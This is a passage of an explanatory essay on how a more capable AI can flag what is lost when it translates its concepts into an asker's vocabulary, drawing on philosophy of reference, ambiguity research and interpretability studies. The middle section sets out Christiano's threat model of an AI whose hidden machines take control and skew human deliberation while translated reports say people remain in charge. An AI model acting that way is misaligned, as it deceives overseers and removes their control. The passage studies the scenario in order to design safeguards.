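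One of the experiments used a simulated fine model in which smoking causes tar deposits and these cause cancer. The coarse model leaves out the tar. The researchers learned the mapping from clean data, then tested it on clean data and on data where every sample had added noise with a standard deviation of 5. The error here is a distance between the translated and the coarse predictions, so lower is better:

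| Method | Error on clean data | Error on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0 (not robust) | 1.25 | 6.74 |
| Radius 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 |
| Radius 0.11 (set by theory) | 2.67 | 11.28 |

With a radius of 2, the error was about 40 per cent higher on clean data but nearly two thirds lower on noisy data. That looks worthwhile for anyone who expects conditions to change. However, 2 was the best of several radii the researchers tried, and the radius derived from their theory did worse than no robustness at all. That radius is meant to cover sampling error in the training data, which is much smaller than the noise they added. This explains why it gave little protection, but not why it made the results worse.

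The results on less artificial data were mixed. For measurements from battery manufacturing, the best robust version had an error of 268 on noisy data, compared with 320 for the best alternative, but the standard deviations were around 140 to 150. The difference was much clearer for images of coloured handwritten digits, where the errors were 48 and 471 respectively. All these tests used linear mappings. They also assumed that the causal graphs of both models were known or could be estimated, but nobody has a causal graph of everything an asker believes.

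### Writing the domain down

Even a well-chosen radius would mean little to most askers, who need a statement in words. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes a framework for judging AI-assisted work in education and research. Under this framework, a validity-domain statement should give at least the intended purpose, the main assumptions, the intended users, the major exclusions and the main reason those exclusions matter. A separate failure rule lists observable warning signs and specifies when to stop and ask a person to review the case.

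The framework scores this part, validity, from 0 to 4. A generic disclaimer gets 1, and work needs at least 3 to pass. Shintani compares two hypothetical packages containing an equation that software fitted to data. The one without stated limits scores 22 out of 28 overall but fails because it gets only 1 for validity. The one with stated limits and tests of where the equation breaks down scores 27 and passes. Shintani assigned these scores as an illustration, and independent raters have not yet tested the scoring.

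Asking for the reason behind an exclusion is a particularly good idea, since it helps the asker with cases the list doesn't mention. But the minimum doesn't include a tolerance, and the probe shows that a boundary means little without one. With that added, the statement might read:

> You can use ½mv² to estimate your probe's impact energy if a figure up to 1 per cent too low is acceptable and the probe's speed, measured relative to the barrier, is no more than 0.115c. Above that speed, the estimate is more than 1 per cent too low because the true energy rises faster than the formula predicts. A probe that would cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon in less than 12 seconds may be too fast for the formula.

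The last sentence gives a warning sign that readers can check with only a known distance and a clock. It leaves a small margin, because the journey would take about 11.1 seconds at 0.115c.

### When the asker can't see the boundary

The probe is a fortunate case because the boundary is a speed, which Newtonians can measure. Suppose instead that the answerer tells Alice's doctor that "sick" predicts the coming week well unless one strain makes up more than a tenth of the bacteria in her lungs. This could be exactly right, but it is useless to a doctor who has never heard of bacteria and so can't tell which side of the boundary Alice is on.

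The answerer could replace the hidden boundary with something observable. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients carry enough of the strain to make "sick" misleading. Of these, 40 have recently been abroad, as have 95 of the other 950. The answerer could then advise the doctor not to rely on the word for anyone who has recently been abroad. This excludes 135 patients, 95 of them unnecessarily. The word is still misleading for 10 of the remaining 865, so the share of misleading cases falls from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

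Software could help find such signs. *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science* (Sutton, Boley and colleagues, 2020) points out that models can look alike when judged by average error even when their performance differs substantially across materials. Subgroup discovery looks for such differences by searching a table for groups of rows in which one column behaves unusually. *Latent Monotonic Feature Discovery for Structural Health Monitoring* notes that the technique keeps its descriptions of these groups short so that experts can inspect them. An answerer could use translation error as that column and describe groups only by things the asker can see. Because the search covers a huge number of possible groups, some will look safe by luck, so the answerer would have to check its chosen group on new cases.

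This won't work if patients on both sides of the boundary look the same to the doctor. The answerer can instead classify each case itself and say, "For Alice, 'sick' gives the right prediction." It can use everything it knows about her, and the doctor doesn't need to understand the boundary.

Many QSAR programs already attach such a verdict to each prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) says it is important that people can verify the verdict independently. That is much harder when the boundary depends on concepts they lack. The framework also treats chemicals near the edge of the domain as intermediate cases that need a closer look. An answerer could likewise give the probability that Alice is inside the domain, instead of a plain yes or no.

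The verdict also has to depend on the decision being made. In the OECD framework's example, a model predicts that a chemical's solubility in water is 0.09 milligrams per litre, with high uncertainty, and the regulatory threshold is 0.10. The regulator can't decide from that prediction. Likewise, a designer can't rely on an uncertain energy prediction when the barrier is rated only slightly above it.

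A verdict on one case has a more basic limitation, which is that people reuse concepts. The doctor who hears that "sick" is fine for Alice will apply the word to her brother that evening, and may give her a drug the answerer never considered. For a single decision, the verdict is probably the better flag because it uses the most information. If the asker is going to go on reasoning without the answerer, even a crude rule about travel is worth adding:

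> "Sick" describes Alice well enough to predict her next week if she rests at home, but not well enough to choose a drug. For other patients, the description is unreliable if they have recently been abroad. Among those who haven't, it will mislead you in about 1 case in 90.

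## What should the answerer say when a question has several readings?

Someone thinking in Newtonian terms might ask whether a particle's mass increased when it was accelerated to 0.6c. The answer is no if "mass" means rest mass, which hasn't changed, and yes if it means momentum divided by speed, which has risen by 25 per cent. An error bound doesn't help, because error has to be measured from a single right answer.

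### One word for two quantities

The philosopher Hartry Field discussed the word "mass" in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that "mass", as Newtonians used it, doesn't determinately refer to one quantity or the other, and that we should see it as partially referring to both. He called this relation *partial denotation*.

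The argument starts from two Newtonian beliefs, that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass stays the same however fast it moves. Relativistic mass, γm₀, gives the right momentum but changes with speed, while rest mass, m₀, stays the same but gives the wrong momentum. No quantity fits both beliefs. Anyone who says that Newton's word "mass" meant rest mass all along has to explain why the belief about momentum counted for less, and nothing in how Newtonians used the word justifies that ranking. They never had to choose between the two quantities, which differ by only about five parts in a billion even for the Earth, which orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second.

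Most physicists now use "mass" to mean only rest mass. An answerer that followed this usage would reply "no" when asked whether an object's mass increases with speed. For an object moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, an asker who then multiplied the unchanged mass by the speed would get a momentum 20 per cent too low.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Paul Feyerabend took the more drastic view that "mass" gets its meaning from the theory around it, so Newton's predictions can neither agree with relativity's nor contradict them. Thomas Kuhn thought people have to learn an old theory's vocabulary like a second language, because it can't be translated. If they are right, the answerer can only decline the question or teach the asker relativity. Field's view is more useful here, because it lets a Newtonian sentence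 be plainly true if it holds for both quantities.

### True on every reading

Philosophers call the general form of this idea *supervaluation*. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, states the version for vague language, in which a statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. For example, "he is tall or he isn't" is true of the 180-centimetre man wherever we draw the line for "tall".

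A rule for answering follows. Each acceptable reading r has its own concept mapping c_r, and so gives its own answer to the question q:

A_r(q) = Answer(q, c_r(P′(s′ | ω)))

If the answer A_r(q) is the same for every reading r, the answerer can give it without qualification. If the answers differ, none of them is true on every reading, so the answerer shouldn't assert any of them alone. It should list the different answers, each with the reading that produces it. For example, "If you mean momentum divided by speed, yes, by 25 per cent" stays true however anyone understands "mass", because it specifies the reading.

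At 0.6c, the reading based on kinetic energy gives a 39 per cent rise in mass. Newtonians could also calculate mass by dividing a force along the direction of travel by the acceleration it causes, which gives a 95 per cent rise. Even if all four readings are acceptable, the answerer can give a plain no to "Did the particle's mass double?"

This rule requires less agreement than a similar test in the philosophy of science. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that an imprecise definition is harmless if the word refers to the same thing however the definition is made precise. Nobody needs to decide whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom", because the same things are atoms either way. "Mass" fails this test, since rest mass and relativistic mass are different quantities. Under the rule here, though, the two readings only have to give the same answer to the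 question asked. The answers can even differ slightly if the asker has stated a tolerance. At 0.1c, rest mass and relativistic mass are only half a per cent apart, so an asker who accepts errors of 1 per cent needs just one figure.

The answerer must keep to one reading throughout each calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", where a listener happily takes "bank" in two senses. Switching between senses of "mass" in a calculation causes errors. An object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 0.6c. Multiplying the relativistic mass by velocity gives the right momentum, but using it in ½mv² gives a kinetic energy 10 per cent too low.

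Supervaluation also has the awkward consequence that "The particle has exactly one mass" is true, because each reading gives one number, even though no number is the particle's mass on every reading. Critics complain that supervaluationists similarly accept that there is a day on which a person stops being a child, then add that they don't really mean there is a sharp threshold. An answerer could avoid misleading anyone by also checking whether the readings agree on the obvious follow-up question. If they give different answers to "Which number?", a plain "yes" to the original question isn't enough.

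### Which readings count?

All of this depends on which readings are acceptable, which Varzi considers a difficult question in practice and in principle. The choice affects how definite the answers look. For example, the answer to "Did the particle's mass increase by more than half?" is a plain no on the readings based on rest, momentum and energy. The reading based on force gives a yes, so adding it turns the plain no into a list of answers. Adding a reading can never turn a list into a plain answer, so an answerer that leaves readings out, whether by mistake or on purpose, will seem more certain than it should.

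A reasonable test is whether the reading preserves some inference that the asker relies on and matches the other readings in ordinary cases. All four readings of "mass" pass, because they converge at low speed and each plays a role that mass played in Newton's theory. But "rest mass on weekdays and momentum divided by speed at weekends" also passes. Papineau excludes gerrymandered candidates like this by allowing a term to refer only to natural properties or kinds. An answerer needs a similar restriction, although people may disagree about what is natural.

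There is also an objection to using precise readings at all. David Sanford, and later Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore, asked how studying precise languages could reveal anything about a vague one. Varzi discusses several replies, including Kit Fine's, that the ways a word could become more precise are already part of its meaning. Fine's reply works well for "mass", because a Newtonian already understands "momentum divided by speed" and just assumes that it always equals the mass at rest.

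A question can have too many readings to answer each one separately. Fine and David Lewis treated vagueness as a kind of extreme ambiguity, in which "child" can mean a human being at most one day old, or at most two days old, and so on through thousands of readings. When readings differ only in their cutoff, the answerer can give the point at which the answer changes, as in "He is tall if your cutoff is 180 centimetres or lower." When they differ in kind, it can group together the readings that lead to the same answer.

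The asker's purpose often determines which reading the answerer should use. Someone who wants to know how hard the particle will push on whatever stops it needs its momentum, so the answerer can use that reading and say so. But a purpose doesn't always pick out one reading, since the same person may also need the energy. If the asker hasn't given a purpose, the answerer has to guess.

An answerer who knows more than the asker can be too generous in guessing what the asker meant. Philip Kitcher's theory of reference uses scientists' beliefs to fix what their words referred to. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, describes a problem with this approach, which is that these beliefs are chosen in retrospect and not by the scientists themselves. An answerer could likewise choose whichever purpose makes the asker's statement correct, and the asker would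 never learn that the word has several readings.

The answerer also shouldn't present its choice of reading as a discovery about what mass really is. Papineau doubts that anything makes one way of refining a term correct. Scientists once thought electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, were fluids. When both theories failed, they kept the word "electricity" but dropped "caloric". Papineau suspects that this had more to do with whether the innovators wanted to seem loyal to their predecessors than with any difference in the facts.

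### Why "60 per cent yes" misleads

It may be tempting to avoid a list by giving each reading a weight w_r and averaging:

P(yes) = sum over readings of w_r × P_r(yes)

Here P_r(yes) is the probability that the answer is yes under reading r. Suppose the asker has specified the reading "momentum divided by speed", but the accelerator's log is damaged and the answerer is only 60 per cent sure that the particle got up to speed. The formula gives 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Now suppose the answerer is certain that the particle got up to speed, but gives weight 0.6 to the reading "momentum divided by speed" and 0.4 to "mass at rest". The result is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, which is also 0.6.

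The asker should react very differently to these two situations. Repairing the log could settle the doubt about speed, but no measurement could settle which meaning of the word to use. If a hundred particles each have their own damaged log, and the doubts are independent, about 60 of the masses will have increased. If the only problem is the word, either all hundred have increased or none has.

Averaging the quantities is no better. With the same weights, the mass at 0.6c would be 1.15 kilograms, which is wrong on both readings because it is 15 per cent above the rest mass and gives a momentum 8 per cent too low. The answerer should keep the probabilities separate: "If you mean momentum divided by speed, there is a 60 per cent chance that it increased. If you mean mass at rest, it didn't."

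A translation can produce this kind of number without anyone intending it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to an outdated model of the world. The agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. Then it learns that there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between.

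De Blanc translates the new model into the old one with a *stochastic map*, which turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and uses a second map to go the other way. A computer search adjusts both maps so that each model can be used in place of the other. If you translate a state into the old model, predict the effect of a move there and translate back, the result should be close to the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations.

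In the best of ten runs, the map sent each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one. The second square went to the old second square, and the fourth to the old third. The middle square went to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496.

These probabilities arise because the middle square is two steps from each end, so it is the old third square counting from the left and the old second counting from the right. They don't express doubt about the agent's position, since the agent may be certain that it is in the middle. An answer of "about 50 per cent" leaves out the two ways of counting, but one sentence giving both readings would explain them. If someone asks whether the agent has reached the right-hand end, the answerer doesn't need to list the readings, because the answer is no on both.

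De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, which is true for the ends but not for the middle square. After a round trip from the new model to the old and back, the middle square keeps only a 28 per cent probability, and the squares on either side get about 36 per cent each. Even in this tiny model, the round trip shows where the translation loses information. De Blanc calls the translation method ad hoc and notes that it is not computationally practical for large models.

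### When the asker never meant either

Weights make more sense for ordinary ambiguity, because there is a fact about what the asker meant. If nine out of ten people who ask when a television series starts mean the American broadcast, the answerer can sensibly put that date first, but it should still keep the dates separate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness explains that a speaker can resolve an ambiguity without departing from literal usage. "Child" can mean someone's offspring or a young person, and the speaker can say which. A Newtonian who asks about mass and hears "Did you mean rest mass or relativistic mass?" can't say which, because the Newtonian concept of mass doesn't include the distinction. Any choice the Newtonian makes is a new decision about how to use the word.

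The encyclopedia has a similar case from John Locke, in which a prince and a cobbler wake up with each other's memories. "The same person" could then mean the one with the same body or the one with the same memories. In ordinary life, body and memories always go together, so people can't tell by introspection which rule they were following.

Another sign is whether the asker stays confident after learning of another reading. Someone who says "All bachelors are men" will stand by it after learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, since they obviously didn't mean seals. But a Newtonian who has just said that a particle's mass is unchanged may well want to take that back on learning that its momentum divided by its speed has risen by a quarter.

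"Which did you mean?" is a good question for ordinary ambiguity, but when the readings depend on a distinction the asker never made, such as one from relativity, it is much better to ask "What will you use the answer for?" The asker can answer that without understanding the physics.

### What language models do with ambiguous questions

Recent experiments study ordinary ambiguity, where people can list the valid answers in advance. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten language models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models answered each question and, separately, judged whether it was ambiguous. Another model checked whether the answers included a clarifying question or a refusal.

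When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models often recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply answering, they asked for clarification at most about 5 per cent of the time, and even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

Those figures probably overstate how often the models failed to mention ambiguity. Su and Cardie told them to answer directly, and their categories have no separate place for an answer that lists several readings. The models were also old by 2026, the newest families being GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5. It is more worrying for translation that, compared with people, the models attributed too much of the ambiguity they identified to shared names and far too little to *scope*, as when "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or a single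 battle. Scope is about how finely to describe something, so it is the category closest to a mismatch between a fine model and a coarse one.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to list up to five readings of a request, each with its answer. In one request, for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward was the share of valid answers that the list covered if the request was ambiguous, and the share of listed answers that were right if it was clear.

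These are the percentages of ambiguous requests for which each method found every valid answer:

| Method | Conversations | Database requests | Unfamiliar databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, instructions only | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| 235-billion-parameter model, instructions only | 45.5 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Small model, trained to copy examples | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

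The gains are large, and the trained model beat one almost sixty times its size. In a check of 60 ambiguous requests, annotators judged that about nine in ten of the stated readings matched the answers given for them. But the model still invented readings. For clear questions in conversations, only 40.7 per cent of its listed answers were right, almost the same as the 40.6 per cent before reinforcement learning. Saparina and Lapata argue that giving extra readings is safer than silently guessing wrong. That is fair when a wrong guess is dangerous, but an asker who gets alternatives to every clear question will find it harder to notice when a question really is ambiguous.

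The training signal is a bigger obstacle for translated concepts. It came from lists of valid answers, which are easy to collect when annotators interpret a question in different ways. Newtonian annotators would all have answered "no" to the question about the particle's mass, so the data would label the question as clear, and the reward would penalise the model for mentioning the momentum reading.

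An answerer is also limited to the readings it can identify. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has different answers for different films. For a model with information about only one film, the question isn't ambiguous. The paper's method, CIRCLECLAR, estimates which answers a model can reach. It turns a candidate answer into a clarification of the question, then checks whether the clarified question leads back to that answer. A superhuman answerer would more often have the opposite problem of finding many readings that the asker has never considered. The same check could still catch readings whose wording doesn't lead to the answers given for them.

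An answerer may miss that a question has several readings if it only rewords the question a few times and checks whether its answers change. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that a model has to understand a question before it can reword it, and in doing so tends to settle on one reading, so the ambiguity disappears before the test begins. An answerer with separate internal concepts for rest mass and relativistic mass could settle on one as soon as it read the word "mass". It would do better to start from what the asker does with the word, such as calculating momentum or comparing weights on a balance, and work out which quantity each use requires. If the uses require different quantities, it can then check whether the difference changes the answer.

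## Can a flag describe something the asker has no concept for?

An answerer can explain every reading of "mass" to a Newtonian, who already understands momentum, energy and speed. But Alice's doctor has never heard of bacteria, so the answerer can't easily explain what "sick" leaves out.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Eliciting latent knowledge", has described a more dangerous case. An AI carries out a plan that involves building tiny machines of a kind people have never thought of. The machines could easily overpower people, and computers built out of the machines are steering the future. But when the concept mapping translates the first part of this history into human terms, people seem to be running things as usual, so the translated answer to "Are we in control?" is yes.

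A more careful question may not help. People could ask whether they are safe and free to think things through as they want, and still get the wrong answer, because the machines may be interfering with their thinking.

### Consequences people can understand

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but later tentatively concluded that it probably isn't one unless something else goes wrong first. He argues that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand.

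For example, the machines can only spoil people's deliberation by changing something that people can describe. Christiano imagines them altering brains slightly, so that neural events people thought were random are biased towards outcomes that lead people to eventually choose to produce more paperclips. People could understand the warning "these events aren't random, and they push you towards paperclips" without understanding the machines.

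People could check this, but only with the answerer's help, because nobody would otherwise know which events to count. Suppose an event should go either way equally often but goes the paperclip way 50.1 per cent of the time. Over a million events, that shift is two standard errors, just about enough to notice.

One objection is that the AI may know about the machines but not what they will do, perhaps because it looks only a few weeks ahead and the damage takes decades. Christiano replies that an AI that is causing trouble with the machines, or could prevent it, must be reasoning about their long-term effects in some way, and people can ask for the results of that reasoning. If the reasoning happens inside computers made of tiny machines, the AI must either understand why those computers will have these effects or be simulating the computers, and it can translate that knowledge instead.

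This covers trouble that the AI planned or could have prevented. It doesn't cover accidents, because an AI can cause harm without having reasoned about it. The argument also holds only "as long as we are otherwise competitive with our AI", which means roughly that people and the systems helping them can do any reasoning that a hostile AI could do. If somebody else's more capable AI built the machines, an honest answerer might notice them but fail to work out what they are for, so it couldn't report their consequences.

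Christiano expects people who deliberate well to find out about the machines eventually, so they can leave the matter to their future selves. This works only if those future selves can still undo the damage.

Even with these gaps, the argument suggests a useful flag. Let h′ be what has happened so far in the answerer's terms, and let e be any future event that the asker can describe. The answerer can forecast e twice, once with everything it knows and once with only what survives translation:

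difference(e) = P′(e | h′) − P′(e | c(h′))

If the difference is large, the translation has dropped something that matters for e, and the answerer should report e. Both forecasts come from the answerer's own model, so it doesn't need to work out how the asker would have predicted e. Knowing only that Alice is sick, the answerer might give a 20 per cent chance that her whole household will be ill within a week. If it gives 85 per cent once it takes the bacteria into account, the doctor should hear about the household. In the case of the machines, the flag might be:

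> Yes, in the sense that people give the orders today and the factories follow them. This answer leaves out something you have no word for. Because of it, if your government orders the new factories to close next year, there is a 90 per cent chance they will keep running. From what you can observe, you would put that chance at about 1 per cent.

People can act on the forecast, but the second sentence would be nearly useless alone because it is true of almost any answer from a superhuman system.

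### Contradictions between known concepts

People can also notice that they are missing a concept when familiar concepts behave strangely. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigator who thinks the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North Pole and the South Pole. The navigator expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who goes down into the round Earth gets closer to both. On the equator, each pole is about 10,000 kilometres away along the surface. A tenth of the way to the Earth's centre, each is about 9,000 kilometres away, measured along a sphere at that depth. The navigator has no concept of depth but can still see that something is wrong.

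Parisini and colleagues look for this pattern in *activations*, lists of numbers that record a neural network's internal state at one point in its processing. They treat each concept as a direction in the space of activations. The directions for known concepts come from a network that has to predict those concepts first and base its answer on them alone. Other directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into recurring features without human labels.

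Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unlabelled feature. The three are *frustrated* if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For the navigator, Z is negative because the two distances oppose each other. Both distances also fall as depth rises, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. The amount of frustration is the size of S₁ × S₂ for the feature that conflicts most strongly, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Parisini and colleagues call this conflict a contradiction, but it is better to think of it as a hint, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another if the correlations are weak enough.

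The ordinary angle between two directions was a poor measure of similarity here because many features have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore trained an unrestricted network on the same task and gave more weight to directions that changed its answer in borderline cases. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, frustration was higher for the round one under the weighted measure (p = 0.005), while the ordinary angle showed no clear difference (p = 0.12). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration also made the network that relied on known concepts less accurate, without making the task harder for the unrestricted one.

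They then tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. In the sarcasm task, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both rise with a third concept, the intensity of sentiment. For each task, they measured the frustration between two concepts with and without a third concept in training. Including the third concept reduced the frustration in both tasks (p = 0.0488 for each).

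This evidence is weak. Each comparison used ten pairs of results and had a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. With ten pairs, the next higher p-value the test can give is 0.0645, so both comparisons passed by the smallest possible margin. The ten results also came from models that shared most of their training data.

Parisini and colleagues also knew what the missing concept was and chose examples in which it conflicted with the others. An answerer would have to find conflicts caused by concepts that nobody has named, and many missing concepts cause no conflict. On a flat Earth, depth has no effect on either distance, so the navigator would see nothing odd. Tiny machines that do nothing until someone tries to close a factory would be just as hard to detect this way.

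When there is a conflict, the answerer can describe it entirely in the asker's terms: "You expect to get further from one pole as you approach the other. On this route, both distances will fall by 10 per cent."

### Coining a word

It would help to name a gap that keeps coming up. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. They accept that a long description might work, but compare this to describing a house every time you want to mention one. Having the word "house" also lets you form "houseboat". A new word avoids suggesting a familiar meaning, whereas calling part of a network a "sentiment neuron" makes it easy to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

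A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method adds a new word with its own embedding and uses it in prompts, each paired with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new embedding until the model favours the preferred responses. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

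Two of the three trained words conveyed human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. One helped it write answers of a requested length. The original model never met the length limits in the test, but met them much more often with the new word. The other word made answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the original Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7, so it had about a 20 per cent chance of finding a randomly chosen target even after 100 guesses. The new word raised that chance substantially.

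Only the third word was meant to communicate a machine's concept to humans. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained the word on those with the highest and lowest scores. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The word therefore captured some of Gemma's standard, but people still can't tell from reading the word what that standard is.

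Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven concepts, such as flattering answers and deliberately wrong ones, and had a small version of Gemma explain each word in English. They tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring how much of the intended change in behaviour it produced. The words produced 92 per cent of the change on average. Long explanations produced 83 per cent, although a stronger model had written these by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. Gemma's first one-word synonym produced only 25 per cent.

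Some failures don't show in the averages. One word produced the full effect, making the model use "like" far more often, but the long explanation of that word produced only 32 per cent of the effect.

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers, and the synonym worked for a reason no person would guess. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

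This is a serious problem for flags, because "lack" would mislead a human reader even though it passes a test of whether machines can act on an explanation. A flag needs the same test with people in place of the second machine. The seven concepts were also ones that people already have. The closest thing to a machine's own concept was a word, from a separate experiment, for responses to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability. The small model produced such responses 67 per cent of the time with the word, compared with 28 per cent when it saw a few examples instead. Those figures measure how well the word controls a model, not whether anyone can understand it.

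### Teaching by example

A new word helps only if the learner can acquire the concept behind it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn what is just beyond their current ability with help from someone more capable. The best evidence that people can learn machine concepts this way comes from chess.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that were stronger along the moves it chose than along moves it rejected. They kept a direction only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test removed 97.6 per cent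 of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and went on to try new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
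| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They point out that the players may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. When they taught the weaker AlphaZero, they checked for this sort of effect by also training it on random positions, but they had no similar comparison for the grandmasters. But the scores may also miss some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

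The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no explanation of the concepts in words. The researchers could describe one concept only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In a puzzle for another concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then moves the bishop back. The advance weakens the opposing king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

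An answerer could do something similar by attaching a few worked examples to a flag. But chess players can see the whole board, so a new chess concept is a new way of using information they already have. Alice's doctor can't see bacteria, so more examples won't help the doctor tell apart patients who look alike.

Learning also has to spread beyond a few experts. The creative moves of superhuman AI have helped Go players improve, according to a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts this with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level but has not given people new intuitions about them.

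### Listing what was left out

When there is no time to teach, the answerer can at least list what it dropped. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) proposes this for an AI that translates between people who see the world differently. The AI would show what the translation discards on the same screen as the translation. For example, a summary would come with a list of the kinds of material it left out, and each option in a decision would come with the kinds of error it makes harder to see.

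Takahashi suggests a first measure of the loss:

ΔI = I(T; Y) − I(T̃; Y)

Here T is the original representation, T̃ is its translation and Y is what somebody wants to know. I is the information, in bits, that one variable gives about another. Suppose the chance that Alice's household falls ill is one half before anyone examines her. If the answerer's full model settles the question (1 bit) and the word "sick" provides only 0.1 bits, the loss is 0.9 bits. Takahashi doesn't think one number can capture everything a translation loses. The display is also untested. Takahashi proposes hypotheses for future experiments, including that people will understand an AI's explanations better when it adapts them to the recipient.

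The asker must also be able to understand any list of omissions. The doctor wouldn't understand "bacteria". Replacing it with "tiny living things in her lungs" would make the list understandable, but that phrase is another lossy translation, which would need its own flag in the doctor's words, and so on. Takahashi wants the AI to report errors that people can no longer detect in the vocabulary they have chosen, but those errors are the hardest to describe in that vocabulary.

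The regress might do little harm if each new note, say, halved the remaining error in the forecasts the asker cares about. Three notes would leave an eighth of the error, and the asker could stop once what remained no longer affected the decision. But the notes may not keep helping at that rate, and the asker can't tell from them how much error remains.

Reporting consequences gives the answerer a better place to stop, because it can report them without naming their cause. The asker first writes down the outcomes that matter, such as deaths, illness or a factory ignoring an order to close. The answerer then compares its two forecasts for every outcome on the list and reports the largest difference:

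> Nothing I have left out changes the chance of any outcome on your list by more than 1 percentage point.

That sentence covers every omission, including those with no human name. Like other error bounds, it depends on the answerer's full model being right.

The asker also has to think of the right outcomes. Someone who has never imagined the machines might leave out the one that matters. Adding a broad item such as "people remain in control" brings back the phrase that translated badly. It would be better to list specific tests of control, such as whether a particular factory would close if ordered to, or whether a vote in five years could still reverse the decision. People can recognise the result of each test without knowing what the machines are, although the tests don't add up to a definition of control.

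## How can people test a flag when they know less than the answerer?

Suppose the answerer tells a clinic that the word "sick" correctly predicts how every patient who hasn't been abroad will fare over the coming week. The clinic can't follow the reasoning behind this claim, but it can check each prediction a week later. One wrong prediction for a patient who hasn't been abroad is enough to show that the claim is false, even to someone who knows nothing about bacteria. The claim may still be false after 300 correct predictions in a row, because failures may be rare.

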